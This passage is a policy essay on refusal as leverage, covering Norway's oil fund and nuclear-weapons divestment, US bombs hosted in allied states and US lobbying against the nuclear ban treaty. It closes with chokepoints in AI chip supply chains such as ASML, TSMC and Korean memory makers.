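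A country can refuse money to nuclear weapons makers without the treaty, as Norway has done through its state fund. The fund invests the country's oil revenue and is the largest of its kind, with assets of more than €2 trillion, according to Euronews' *Norway may open €2 trillion wealth fund to nuclear weapons makers* (2026). In 2004, thirteen years before the treaty, it adopted ethical guidelines that bar companies whose weapons "violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use", as quoted in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Government Pension Fund*. The government counted nuclear weapons among these from the start. In January 2006 it excluded seven companies on these grounds, including Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman.

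The fund has never applied the rule completely, because it excludes companies one at a time after advice from an ethics council. In 2024 it excluded General Dynamics, L3Harris and the Indian company Larsen & Toubro. It still had $6.1 billion invested in the 25 companies on the campaign's latest list. *Argumentasjonsnotat Oljefondet* (2025), a Norwegian briefing paper that argues for stricter guidelines, lists RTX, Rolls-Royce, Thales and Leonardo among the fund's nuclear holdings. The council and the campaigners evidently disagree about which companies make key components.

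The exclusion is now in doubt after a dispute that began over other companies. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in five Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel used to demolish houses in Gaza, and the American government objected strongly. In November the parliament asked for a review of the guidelines and halted new exclusions during the review. The instructions to the review committee stressed rivalry between great powers, according to Wergeland and Lydersen (2026), in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* ("New report on oil fund ethics").

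The committee reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France (Tveitdal, 2026, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, "Doesn't want to tighten the oil fund's climate requirements"). Its chair, the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, said that producing the weapons is ethical "as long as it is within the Non-Proliferation Treaty", according to ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg, who used to lead NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on the alliance's nuclear weapons while its fund can't invest in the companies that make them.

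Stoltenberg has a point about consistency, though Norway could also resolve the paradox by relying less on the weapons. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the Greens, the Socialist Left, the Liberals and members of the governing Labour Party oppose the proposal. Only the right-wing Progress Party clearly welcomed it. The government will consult before making its own proposal, and Muñoz and Snyder expect parliament to vote in June 2027.

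Several private institutions have already relaxed their rules. Danske Bank invests in more nuclear weapon makers than before. The German insurer Allianz, a large investor in these companies, announced in March 2025 that it would also include them in funds it markets as responsible. The Danish pension fund PFA and the Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar, which had excluded the industry entirely, have loosened their policies. The Swedish bank SEB permits business with nuclear weapon companies headquartered in NATO countries. In a survey by the investment bank Jefferies, 34% of fund managers allowed investment in nuclear weaponry and 38% prohibited holding the makers' shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'* (2026).

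Under both SEB's rule and the Norwegian proposal, whether a weapon is acceptable depends on which state owns it, so an American missile is acceptable and an Indian one may not be. The ban treaty's parties reject that distinction. Such an exclusion puts no pressure on the three nuclear-armed states whose producers rely most on Western investors.

European Union policy has moved in a similar direction. EU sustainable-finance rules require many funds to disclose their exposure to "controversial weapons", and many European investors count nuclear weapons among these in their own policies. In 2025, twelve European financial institutions asked the EU to widen its definition. At the end of December the European Commission published a notice that replaced the term with "prohibited weapons" and limited it to anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The notice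 states that nuclear weapons are not covered and that the defence industry "enhances sustainability".

Funds may still exclude nuclear weapon makers. But managers can no longer cite the EU's definition to defend the exclusion, and clients who want it dropped can cite the notice. The new term is also less neutral than it looks, because the Commission didn't require all EU members to agree before calling a weapon prohibited. It counts cluster munitions as prohibited although Poland and Greece never joined the ban on them.

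### What selling shares does to a company's costs

Selling a company's shares can hurt the company by raising its cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for providing money. The sale itself doesn't take money out of the company's accounts. Suppose a share is expected to earn $8 a year indefinitely. If investors demand 8%, they will pay $100 for it, and if they demand 8.5%, they will pay about $94. At 8.5%, the company raises less money from each new share it issues, and a factory that would return 8.2% a year is no longer worth building.

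Investors who exclude the company can cause such a rise only if the remaining investors want a higher return for holding the shares that the others sold. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen modelled this in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). If the excluded shares are about as volatile as the market as a whole, their reasoning gives roughly:

Δr ≈ P × w × (1 − ρ²) × γ / (1 − γ)

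Here Δr is the rise in the company's cost of capital, and P is the extra return investors demand for holding the stock market instead of safe bonds. The symbol w is the excluded companies' share of the market's total value, ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares, and γ is the fraction of all investors' wealth that belongs to investors who refuse to hold them.

The last term gives the extra amount that each remaining investor must hold. If investors with half of all wealth refuse, γ / (1 − γ) equals 1 and the others have to double their holdings. The term with ρ measures how much of the risk is specific to these companies. If their shares moved exactly with the rest of the market, ρ would be 1 and the effect would be zero, because an investor could buy more of them, sell some other shares and bear the same risk as before.

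Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that American ethical funds raise the cost of capital by less than 0.005 of a percentage point, and that ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise it by one percentage point. They also examined companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible shares and could not detect any effect.

For nuclear weapon makers, the table uses round but plausible values of 6% for P, 1% for the companies' share of the market and 0.7 for ρ. The last column shows the extra annual cost for a company with $10 billion of capital.

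| Wealth that refuses | Rise in cost of capital | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008 percentage points | $0.8 million |
| 38% | 0.019 percentage points | $1.9 million |
| 50% | 0.031 percentage points | $3.1 million |
| 90% | 0.275 percentage points | $27.5 million |

The second row uses the figure of 38% of fund managers from the Jefferies survey. The true share of wealth is probably lower, since the largest managers hold these stocks. The effect grows quickly only near the bottom of the table, where few willing investors remain.

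Some evidence suggests larger effects. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares earned roughly three percentage points a year more than comparable shares, which suggests that shunned companies pay more for capital. In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi studied a group that included weapons makers and found that other characteristics, such as high profitability, could explain the higher returns. The size of the effect is therefore still disputed, although three points would be far more than the model allows.

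### When the customer is a government

An ordinary company with higher costs may lose business to a cheaper rival, but the makers of nuclear weapons sell to governments that regard the product as essential and often have only one supplier. In 2024 the Pentagon kept the Sentinel missile, which Northrop Grumman is building, although its estimated cost had risen by 81% to about $141 billion. A government that accepts an extra $63 billion is unlikely to cancel a missile because investors have added a few million dollars a year to the contractor's costs. Even if the cost of capital rose by Hong and Kacperczyk's three percentage points, the extra cost on $10 billion of capital would be $300 million a year.

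Governments also provide much of the capital themselves. The Pentagon pays large contractors most of their costs while the work is under way, which reduces how much the contractors need to borrow. The American government owns the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble warheads, and pays a group of companies led by BWX Technologies to run it, so investors can't cut off the plant's funding.

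Private financiers have less influence over Russia's arsenal, because state-owned or state-controlled companies build it and PAX and ICAN found no private financiers to list. They also found little reliable information about Chinese companies. Refusing to finance the makers of nuclear weapons therefore mainly affects the United States, Britain and France, which gives their allies a reason to oppose it even if they would like to see fewer nuclear weapons.

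### Reputation and bank loans

Campaigners reply that exclusion can work without affecting share prices. ICAN's submission to the Norwegian review (2026) describes its work with financial institutions since 2013 to persuade companies to leave the nuclear weapons business, with disinvestment following in some cases. PAX and ICAN concede that one institution alone is unlikely to create enough pressure, but argue that a few acting for the same stated reason can influence a company's strategy. A treaty helps by giving institutions that shared reason.

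Their best examples come from cluster munitions. Lockheed Martin stopped making rockets and missiles that carry them and said it hoped investors would put the company back in their portfolios. This is fairly good evidence, since the company had no obvious need to mention investors. Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs, and financial commentators suggested that it wanted to attract European shareholders. But orders had also dried up, and the US government had stopped shipments to Saudi Arabia a few months earlier.

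General Dynamics and Honeywell are both still on the 2026 list of nuclear weapon makers. Many investors exclude companies for making either cluster munitions or nuclear weapons, so the companies' different responses probably depend on how much business they would have to give up. Cluster munitions were a small and shrinking product. General Dynamics' outstanding nuclear weapons contracts could be worth $28 billion or more and Honeywell's could be worth $75 billion, and few shareholders would want a board to turn down that much business.

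When a company leaves, another can take over the work. Jacobs Solutions was part of the group that runs the American nuclear test site in Nevada until September 2024, when it spun off that business. The business merged with Amentum, which now does the work, and PAX and ICAN moved Jacobs to a watchlist and put Amentum on the main list. Nothing suggests investors' objections caused the spin-off, but the result would have been the same if they had. Investor pressure may also change what companies say about their business more than it changes the business. Larsen & Toubro has declared since 2021 that it makes no nuclear weapons or components, but in 2023 its website still described its work on the launch system for an Indian nuclear-capable missile. The Norwegian fund excluded it the following year.

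Refusing to lend to a company is more promising than selling its shares, because a company that loses its bank has to find new money, while one whose shareholder sells does not. In *Can Finance Save the World?*, Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies borrowed less and were more likely to close plants after banks they relied on stopped lending to the industry. So refusal by lenders can affect what a company does, at least in an industry that many banks have left and whose customers can buy something else.

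Nuclear weapon makers have better access to credit. Six American banks provided about 46% of the loans and underwriting in the latest count. The French bank BNP Paribas provided $1.7 billion less than in the previous count, while the ten largest creditors together provided $34 billion more. Smaller suppliers are probably more vulnerable to a bank's refusal, since a workshop that makes one valve for a missile may depend on a local bank and can't issue bonds in New York. If no other company makes the valve, that bank's refusal could delay the missile more than selling $1 billion of Boeing shares would.

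## Persuading allied states to stop hosting, against pressure from nuclear-armed states

Umbrella states, unlike most members of the ban treaty, have a lot they could withhold from a nuclear-armed state. Their air bases hold American nuclear bombs, their pilots train to drop them, and their companies make parts of French and Russian missiles. If one of the more involved governments joined the treaty, a nuclear-armed state would lose something it uses now. None has joined, and the United States began lobbying its allies against the treaty before negotiations started.

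### What umbrella states contribute

Norwegian People's Aid found 38 states assisting or encouraging forbidden acts in 2025, none of which belongs to the treaty. They are the 33 umbrella states, the Marshall Islands, where American test missiles land, and four nuclear-armed states that help each other or their allies (the United States, Russia, Britain and France). The organisation sorts the umbrella states' conduct into seven kinds.

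| Conduct in 2025 | Number | Umbrella states |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing an ally's nuclear weapons | 33 | All |
| Taking part in nuclear planning | 33 | All |
| Providing aircraft or other forces for nuclear missions | 15 | Belarus, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Sweden, Turkey |
| Joining nuclear strike exercises | 13 | The same, without Greece and Hungary |
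| Guarding or servicing nuclear bases | 6 | Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey |
| Letting companies make key parts | 5 | Belarus, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Owning shares in those companies | 4 | Belarus, Germany, Italy, Spain |

Seven of the fifteen states that provide forces have aircraft or missiles that can deliver an ally's nuclear weapons. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands keep such aircraft for NATO, and Greece and Turkey keep them as a reserve. Belarus has aircraft and short-range Iskander missiles for Russian warheads. A nuclear-armed ally couldn't quickly replace these forces with another country's, because the aircraft need special equipment and the crews need training.

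The other eight would probably send conventional aircraft to escort or refuel the bombers. NATO publishes no list of the countries with this role, so Norwegian People's Aid infers it largely from which countries attend the Steadfast Noon exercise. Norway and Sweden, for example, appear in two rows of the table based on much the same evidence.

The ownership row is weaker still. Spain owns about 4% of Airbus, which owns 37.5% of the missile maker MBDA, giving Spain an indirect stake of about 1.5% in MBDA. The organisation counts ownership as assistance only if the stake is significant or controlling. Italy's 30% stake in Leonardo fits that test better, and Belarus owns all of Volat, which builds the Russian missile launcher.

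### The seven hosts

Norwegian People's Aid lists seven states as hosting foreign nuclear weapons in 2025: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and Belarus. The first five hold about 100 to 120 American B61 bombs at six air bases. Aviano in Italy and Incirlik in Turkey are thought to have 20 to 30 each, and the other four bases 10 to 15 each.

Under this arrangement, known as nuclear sharing, the bombs stay in underground vaults in American custody. In a war, the United States would have to release them before European pilots could fly them to their targets. The agreements with each host are secret, and the Dutch government will neither confirm nor deny that the bombs are there. This secrecy makes it harder for the Dutch parliament to debate sending them back.

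It is unclear whether Britain hosts American nuclear weapons. American budget documents from 2022 to 2024 suggested that RAF Lakenheath in Suffolk would get a nuclear mission, which would bring the weapons back to Britain for the first time in 15 years. Some signs suggest that bombs have already arrived, but major security upgrades there were unfinished, and the British government won't comment. Britain also plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs.

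Russia and Belarus announced in late 2023 that the deployment of Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus was complete, and a year later President Alexander Lukashenko spoke of dozens of warheads. Satellite images show new security features at a depot near Asipovichy, but no public evidence proves that warheads are inside. Russia says it would keep control of them, as the United States does with its bombs. The seven listed states therefore either host foreign nuclear weapons or have made serious preparations to, and only five are reasonably certain to have them.

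The four questions about refusal suggest that a single host has little material leverage. The bombs in Europe are roughly 3% of an American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads. If the Netherlands sent back its 10 to 15 bombs, about a tenth of the European total, the United States could probably store them at another European base or at home. Losing the Dutch aircraft and crews would matter more, but most of the mission would remain intact. An eviction would do more damage as an example, because the Belgian and German governments would then have to explain to their parliaments why they were still hosting American bombs.

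### What an ally would have to change

The changes the treaty requires depend on what an ally does now. Canada or Portugal would mainly have to stop endorsing nuclear weapons and taking part in nuclear planning. Norway would also have to keep its aircraft out of the Steadfast Noon nuclear exercise. A host would have to do all this, end its own aircraft's nuclear role, and have the bombs removed by the deadline the treaty's parties set. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands would also have to deal with their missile companies.

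Norwegian People's Aid suggests a footnote for allies that want to stay in NATO. It could be a single sentence rejecting the possession and use of nuclear weapons on the state's behalf, but no NATO member has yet added one. Japan and South Korea, which consult the United States under separate arrangements, would have to assure the treaty's parties that those talks excluded nuclear planning.

PAX's *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) called it a myth that joining the treaty would end a country's part in NATO operations. Dall (2017) took the opposite view in a brief for the European Leadership Network, arguing that NATO membership is incompatible with the treaty's principles for as long as nuclear weapons remain central to the alliance. The Dutch delegation had said much the same at the negotiations. Dall and PAX disagree less than they seem to, since Dall is describing NATO's present policy and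 PAX is describing what the law would permit.

Some countries have signed the treaty while keeping a nuclear-armed ally. The Philippines is a party and has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Kazakhstan is a party, Kyrgyzstan signed in 2025, and both belong to Russia's military alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization. But that alliance has never adopted an official document giving itself a nuclear role, so its members had no common nuclear policy to reject. A NATO member that rejected nuclear deterrence would be in a more awkward position, because NATO called it the cornerstone of its security in 2024.

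### The American paper of October 2016

On 17 October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a paper on the military effects of a nuclear weapons ban, shortly before the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on whether to open negotiations. According to ICAN (2016), Washington asked its allies to vote against the resolution, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away if talks began anyway. On 27 October the committee approved the talks by 123 votes to 38. Every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained.

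Hall (2016), in *NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence*, quotes the paper at length. American officials had reviewed a list of provisions that a UN working group had suggested for a treaty and identified at least nine that would directly affect the defence of allies in Europe and Asia. The list was only a collection of proposals, as PAX pointed out at the time, and the negotiators later dropped some of them. The table compares the officials' main fears with the final treaty.

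| What Washington feared | What the treaty did |
|---|---|
| Allies could no longer help with nuclear planning, training or use | Banned assistance in general, without mentioning planning |
| The navy could no longer stay silent about nuclear weapons on its ships | Left out transit and required no inspection of visiting ships |
| Nuclear-capable bombers could no longer fly missions to reassure allies | Set no rule for such aircraft; Norwegian People's Aid accepts support for them unless the mission is clearly nuclear |
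| An ally that signed might feel obliged to block all NATO nuclear cooperation | Left this open, since a party may not encourage possession |
| Other allies might withdraw from nuclear decisions under pressure at home | Left this to domestic politics |

American officials also warned that a ban could affect countries that stayed out, even before it entered into force, because a state that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratifying it. A commenter on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* quotes this warning and doubts that signature alone could override a country's existing defence agreements. Dan Joyner, the lawyer who runs the site, saw the American paper as a preview of the legal arguments that nuclear-armed states would use if the treaty's drafters were careless.

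Pressure also reached states outside NATO. Hall, who works for ICAN's German branch, watched Afghanistan's delegate leave the room just before the vote and return for the next one. At least seven states that voted on the committee's other resolutions missed this one, and some delegates admitted privately that they didn't want to risk their applications to join NATO. This is a campaigner's account, but the absences are on record and their pattern is hard to explain by chance.

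Parliament helps explain why the Netherlands joined the treaty talks despite pressure from nuclear-armed states. Chatham House (2021) names a motion proposed in parliament in April 2016 as an important reason for the government's decision. But parliament could not make the government accept the treaty. The government voted against it, citing its obligations to NATO, weak verification and the risk to the NPT.

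### The letters to Sweden and to the treaty's parties

Sweden, then a close NATO partner but not a member, voted for the treaty in July 2017, and Foreign Minister Margot Wallström intended to sign it. The American defence secretary, Jim Mattis, then wrote to his Swedish counterpart. *Mattis reportedly threatens Swedish defense cooperation over nuclear treaty* (Defense News, 2017) relays an account of the letter obtained by the newspaper Dagens Nyheter. Mattis reportedly warned that signing would rule out later NATO membership and could affect Sweden's privileged partnership with the alliance, which was due for renewal that October. One source also feared that signing could harm joint arms projects. The Swedish company Saab was then designing a training jet with Boeing for the US Air Force.

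The Pentagon wouldn't discuss the letter but confirmed that it strongly discouraged states from signing the treaty. Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official responsible for NATO policy, doubted the threat because Sweden was a friend in a dangerous region and downgrading the relationship would hurt the United States too. Daily Sabah's *Sweden defies US, NATO threats over UN nuclear ban treaty* (2018) quoted Wallström as saying "We do not care about threats", but RUSI's *Sweden's Choice* reported that Sweden's defence minister opposed signing and its prime minister kept quiet.

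The Swedish government asked a diplomat, Lars-Erik Lundin, to study the consequences. In *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde till konventionen* ("Inquiry into the consequences of a Swedish accession to the treaty"), Lundin (2019) called it unrealistic to expect that Sweden could join without harming its cooperation with the nuclear powers. The United States, France and Britain had said publicly that joining would harm it, and many NATO allies told him the same in interviews. He thought Sweden had more to lose than most signatories because of its exposed position near Russia and its extensive defence cooperation.

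Lundin also warned that if Sweden joined the treaty and declared what it took "assist" to mean, its partners might doubt that the reading would last. That would be a problem for companies and researchers in long joint projects, who need to know the rules years ahead. The same doubt would apply to any other state that joined on its own reading, and to a NATO footnote. The treaty's parties could remove much of this doubt by agreeing on a definition.

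In July 2019 Sweden announced that it would not sign the treaty for the time being. The American threat probably contributed, since it gave the defence minister a concrete consequence to cite, but he had his own objections and Lundin had found others, including the treaty's weak inspection provisions. Signing would have meant risking Sweden's security on the assumption that Washington would not carry out the threat, though Townsend may well have been right that it never would have.

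The third intervention, in October 2020, failed. The treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed when the United States wrote to states that had ratified or joined it. It told them, "We believe that you have made a strategic error", and urged them to withdraw (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*, 2020). None did, and the treaty reached 50 ratifications within days. Most of these governments had no American bases or joint arms projects at stake, and Washington doesn't seem to have offered them anything for leaving.

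### Did the ban threaten operations or unity?

Supporters often take this lobbying as proof that the treaty matters. They reason that Washington would not have needed to write to anyone if a ban without the nuclear-armed states were meaningless, as it claimed. The best answer from the other side is in *The Real Problem With a Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Harries, 2017), which argues that the treaty could fail to bring disarmament closer and still damage extended deterrence, the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. For example, it might add to pressure on host countries not to replace their nuclear-capable aircraft.

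The 2016 paper describes real operations. A host that joined the treaty would have to send its bombs away, and no later change to the draft treaty removed that risk. But Washington asked all its allies to vote no, including Iceland, which has no armed forces, and Luxembourg, whose nuclear role goes no further than planning. The officials were also concerned about unity, warning that a split could "splinter Alliance consensus".

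Operational concerns explain the later letters less well. ICAN's *Swedish foreign minister wants to sign the ban* quotes a campaigner who objected that Sweden's cooperation with the United States and NATO involved no nuclear weapons. Washington may have wanted to keep open the option of using Swedish airspace in a nuclear crisis, or worried that a respectable Western signatory would encourage others. By 2020 it was writing to states that gave its nuclear forces no help. It most likely sent that letter to keep the treaty from gaining legal standing.

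Christopher Ford, an American official who worked on non-proliferation, suggested a further reason in New Paradigms Forum's *Responding to the “Ban”*. He warned that some might read the treaty as forbidding any security relationship with a country that relies on nuclear weapons, which could cut dozens of states off from their protectors. Even Norwegian People's Aid rejects that interpretation, but Ford's warning did give hesitant governments a reason to stay out.

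Harries's more serious objection is that the treaty puts pressure only on democracies. Protesters can influence a Dutch or German government, but Russia and China don't face the same pressure at home, so the treaty would weaken Western alliances without affecting Russian or Chinese arsenals. The list of hosts supports this. The five hosts of American bombs are democracies or partial democracies that have had long public arguments about them, while Lukashenko asked Russia for its weapons and Belarus has no free parliament to object. Kazakhstan is a partial exception, because its membership in the treaty makes Russian missile tests on its territory a breach, though Russia isn't known to have cancelled a launch for that reason.

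### What voters want

Campaigners hope voters will push allied governments to join the treaty. Polls that PAX cites found support near or above 80% in Belgium, Denmark, Iceland, Italy and Spain. Simple questions about banning nuclear weapons tend to produce such figures because they leave out the possible drawbacks of joining.

In September 2020, researchers asked 1,603 adults in the Netherlands whether the country should join the nuclear ban treaty under different conditions. Only 13% thought it should never join. Fifty-nine percent supported joining once all the nuclear-armed states had, 49% joining alongside other European NATO members, and 48% joining regardless of what other countries did. People judged each option separately, so the groups overlap. With a margin of error of about five points, the Dutch were roughly evenly split on joining regardless of other countries, the only option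 their government could carry out by itself.

Support for going alone was highest among people aged 30 or younger, at 59%. Voters for the four governing parties opposed it by about two to one. A Dutch government made up of similar parties would therefore lose little by staying out.

Japanese support looks firmer. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019. One randomly chosen group of 260 simply read a description of the treaty and said whether Japan should join: 75% said yes, 17.7% no, and the rest were undecided. Each of four other groups first read an argument against joining:

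- the treaty might weaken the American nuclear umbrella;
- it had no effective way to verify disarmament;
- it might undermine the NPT;
- most people like the respondent opposed it (an invented claim, which the researchers corrected afterwards).

Support stayed between 72% and 75% in every group. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of roughly ten points or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect from the arguments. The survey also began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when Japanese news covers the survivors heavily. A University of Tokyo survey of 2,000 people in February 2025 found only about half in favour. More than a quarter chose a neutral answer, which that survey offered, so the lower figure doesn't prove that support has fallen.

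Americans were easier to persuade against the treaty. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 1,219 people, in which official criticism increased opposition. Baron and colleagues report that the arguments about security and weak verification each cut support by nearly 20 percentage points. A later reply by Herzog, Baron and Gibbons reports that another team reproduced the results and found that the effects differed between men and women. The experiments measure opinion minutes after a single message, so they don't show how voters would respond to a long campaign in which both sides argue.

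The Japanese result is the most useful to the treaty's supporters, because three-quarters of the public wanted to join and the government's arguments didn't change their minds. It is also the most discouraging, because Japan still didn't join. Baron and colleagues suggested that Japan might at least send observers to the first meeting of the treaty's parties, in 2022, but it didn't. Voters who favour the treaty evidently don't choose a government on that basis.

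### More hosting since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed most allied governments further from the treaty. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO within months. Sweden, which had voted to adopt the treaty in 2017, became a NATO member in 2024 and sent aircraft to Steadfast Noon, NATO's nuclear exercise, in October 2025. Other umbrella states have also expanded their conventional support for nuclear missions, according to Norwegian People's Aid.

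Several governments have asked for weapons or said that they might accept them. In 2024, Poland's president declared the country ready to host NATO nuclear weapons, and he repeated the call in March 2025. Estonia's defence minister said in June 2025 that the country was ready to host nuclear-capable aircraft, and its foreign minister later wouldn't rule out hosting the weapons themselves. Lithuania's constitution forbids weapons of mass destruction on its territory, but its defence minister said the country could revisit the ban if allies made realistic proposals.

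NATO told Russia in 1997 that it had no intention, plan or reason to store nuclear weapons in the countries that joined later, which include all three. In December 2021 its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the alliance had no plans to station them in any new country. The work at Lakenheath began to appear in American budgets soon afterwards.

France has become a second possible supplier of nuclear weapons to allies by offering to give its deterrent a "European dimension". Poland's president said he was open to French weapons as well as American ones, and Denmark's prime minister declined to rule anything out. Germany has considered hosting French nuclear-capable aircraft. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, wanted a wider European umbrella because he didn't think France should be the only nuclear power in the EU. Norwegian People's Aid considers it unlikely that Germany or Sweden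 would host French or British warheads in peacetime, though German or Swedish pilots might help deliver them.

These offers reduce the existing hosts' leverage. If Belgium expelled its American bombs, the United States might move them to Britain or Poland, and Belgium's neighbours might turn to France for extra protection. A new base would need vaults and security works, so the move would take time, but it would be easier than in 2017, when no other ally was publicly asking for the bombs.

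Fear has also shifted public opinion. In a 2025 poll by South Korea's Asan Institute, 76.2% wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons and 66.3% wanted American ones to return. Only 48.9% trusted the United States to use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea. Doubt about a protector can therefore lead a country towards more nuclear weapons as easily as towards the treaty.

Allied interest in the treaty's meetings has also declined. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed the first meeting in 2022, and all but the Netherlands returned in 2023. Germany and Norway stayed away from the third in March 2025. Observing had not committed them to anything, so their absence is a small but clear sign of how much the political mood had changed.

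Supporters reply that stigma takes time. Beatrice Fihn, then head of ICAN, predicted in 2020 that pressure on the nuclear-armed states would grow over the years, and Norwegian People's Aid notes that the treaty is gaining members about as fast as the NPT and the ban on biological weapons did. The NPT's history is somewhat encouraging, since France and China joined only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. But the NPT let them keep their weapons, so they gave up far less than the ban treaty would require.

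Even if the treaty is persuading allies slowly, there should be early signs, such as a footnote in a NATO document or a host letting its nuclear role lapse. Few have appeared recently. A critique published by the Lowy Institute argues that the treaty isn't winning over the states that would have to make sacrifices under it, and that supporters must show those states how to be equally safe without nuclear weapons. That seems a fair demand of anyone trying to persuade Poland or Estonia. It is weaker for Belgium or the Netherlands, which could give up the bombs they host and still have American conventional forces and NATO's defence guarantee.

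A host can most easily end its nuclear role when its aircraft wear out, because it can then choose not to buy nuclear-capable replacements. Harries expected the treaty to have its effect at that point, but most hosts have chosen nuclear-capable aircraft. The Netherlands now flies F-35s in the nuclear role, Germany has ordered them for the same role, and the United States has replaced the older bombs with the B61-12 and is modernising the storage vaults. The new aircraft should last for decades, so a government that wants to end its nuclear role sooner will have to give up equipment it has only just paid for.

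## Refusing chips and chipmaking equipment to frontier AI projects

The United States could find another ally to host its nuclear bombs, or do without hosts. Some of the current hosts, and Taiwan, would be much harder to replace in making AI chips, so this is probably where refusal has the best chance of restraining a powerful state. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and factories in Taiwan make most of the processors that frontier AI projects train on.

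### How an AI chip is made and who holds each stage

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. All three use design software that comes mainly from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. A factory, or fab, then builds the chip on a silicon wafer in dozens of layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it with a lithography machine, and etches the pattern into the material below. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, while older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light print the coarser ones. Manufacturers then mount the finished processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep it working.

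The table applies the four questions about refusal to each stage. The shares are rounded and mostly date from 2025, and the replacement times are rough estimates.

| Stage | Main suppliers and share | Replacement time | Who else would have to refuse | Sales at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | 10 years or more | Nobody | Most of ASML's sales outside China |
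| Leading-edge manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | 3 to 5 years | South Korea, for Samsung | Up to three-quarters of TSMC's sales |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 80% | 2 to 4 years | Taiwan and Japan, for Micron | A large part of SK Hynix's sales |
| EUV photoresist | Several Japanese companies, about 90% | 1 to 3 years | A few small producers elsewhere | Small |
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies, over 80% | Several years | Nobody outside the United States | Sales to the refused country |

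EUV lithography is the clearest chokepoint, since ASML is the only supplier. TSMC's leading-edge manufacturing is nearly as hard to replace. Samsung and Intel can make chips of a similar class, but Nvidia would have to redesign its processors for their fabs and then wait for those fabs to expand.

South Korea's control over the memory supply is a little weaker. The American company Micron makes about a fifth of the world's HBM, so it would have to make five times as much to replace both Korean companies. But Micron makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, so those governments could make a Korean refusal much harder to get around.

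A Japanese refusal to supply photoresist would disrupt chipmaking soonest. Fabs use photoresist every day and can't stockpile it for long because it spoils within about a year, whereas lithography machines last for decades.

A chip has to pass through every stage of production, so one refusal is enough to stop a project if nobody can replace that stage, whereas ten interchangeable hosts would all have to refuse. If the governments holding the four stages outside the United States each refused independently with probability 0.2, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The real chance is much lower, because all four governments rely on the United States for protection and would probably give way for the same reason.

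### Japan's chemicals and China's rare earths

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) or fluorinated polyimide (used in flexible screens). Japan cited security, but the two countries were quarrelling over Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. Japan exported no hydrogen fluoride to South Korea that August.

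Korean chip production never stopped. Companies used their stockpiles and bought elsewhere, and by January 2020 the Korean company Soulbrain was ready to mass-produce hydrogen fluoride of the purity that chipmakers need. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell 86% in two years, from $66.9 million in 2018 to $36.3 million in 2019 and $9.4 million in 2020. Japan's share of South Korea's total hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 42% in 2018 to about 8% in 2022.

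Photoresist was harder to replace. Japan supplied 93% of South Korea's imports in 2018 and still supplied about 77% in 2022. But Japan granted its first photoresist licence about a month after the restrictions began, so the episode doesn't show what a long refusal would have done. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new Korean president offered to compensate the labourers through a Korean foundation. By then Japanese companies had permanently lost most of the hydrogen fluoride business, where Japan's share had been smaller than in photoresist.

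China had a better position in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, motors and many electronic components. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week.

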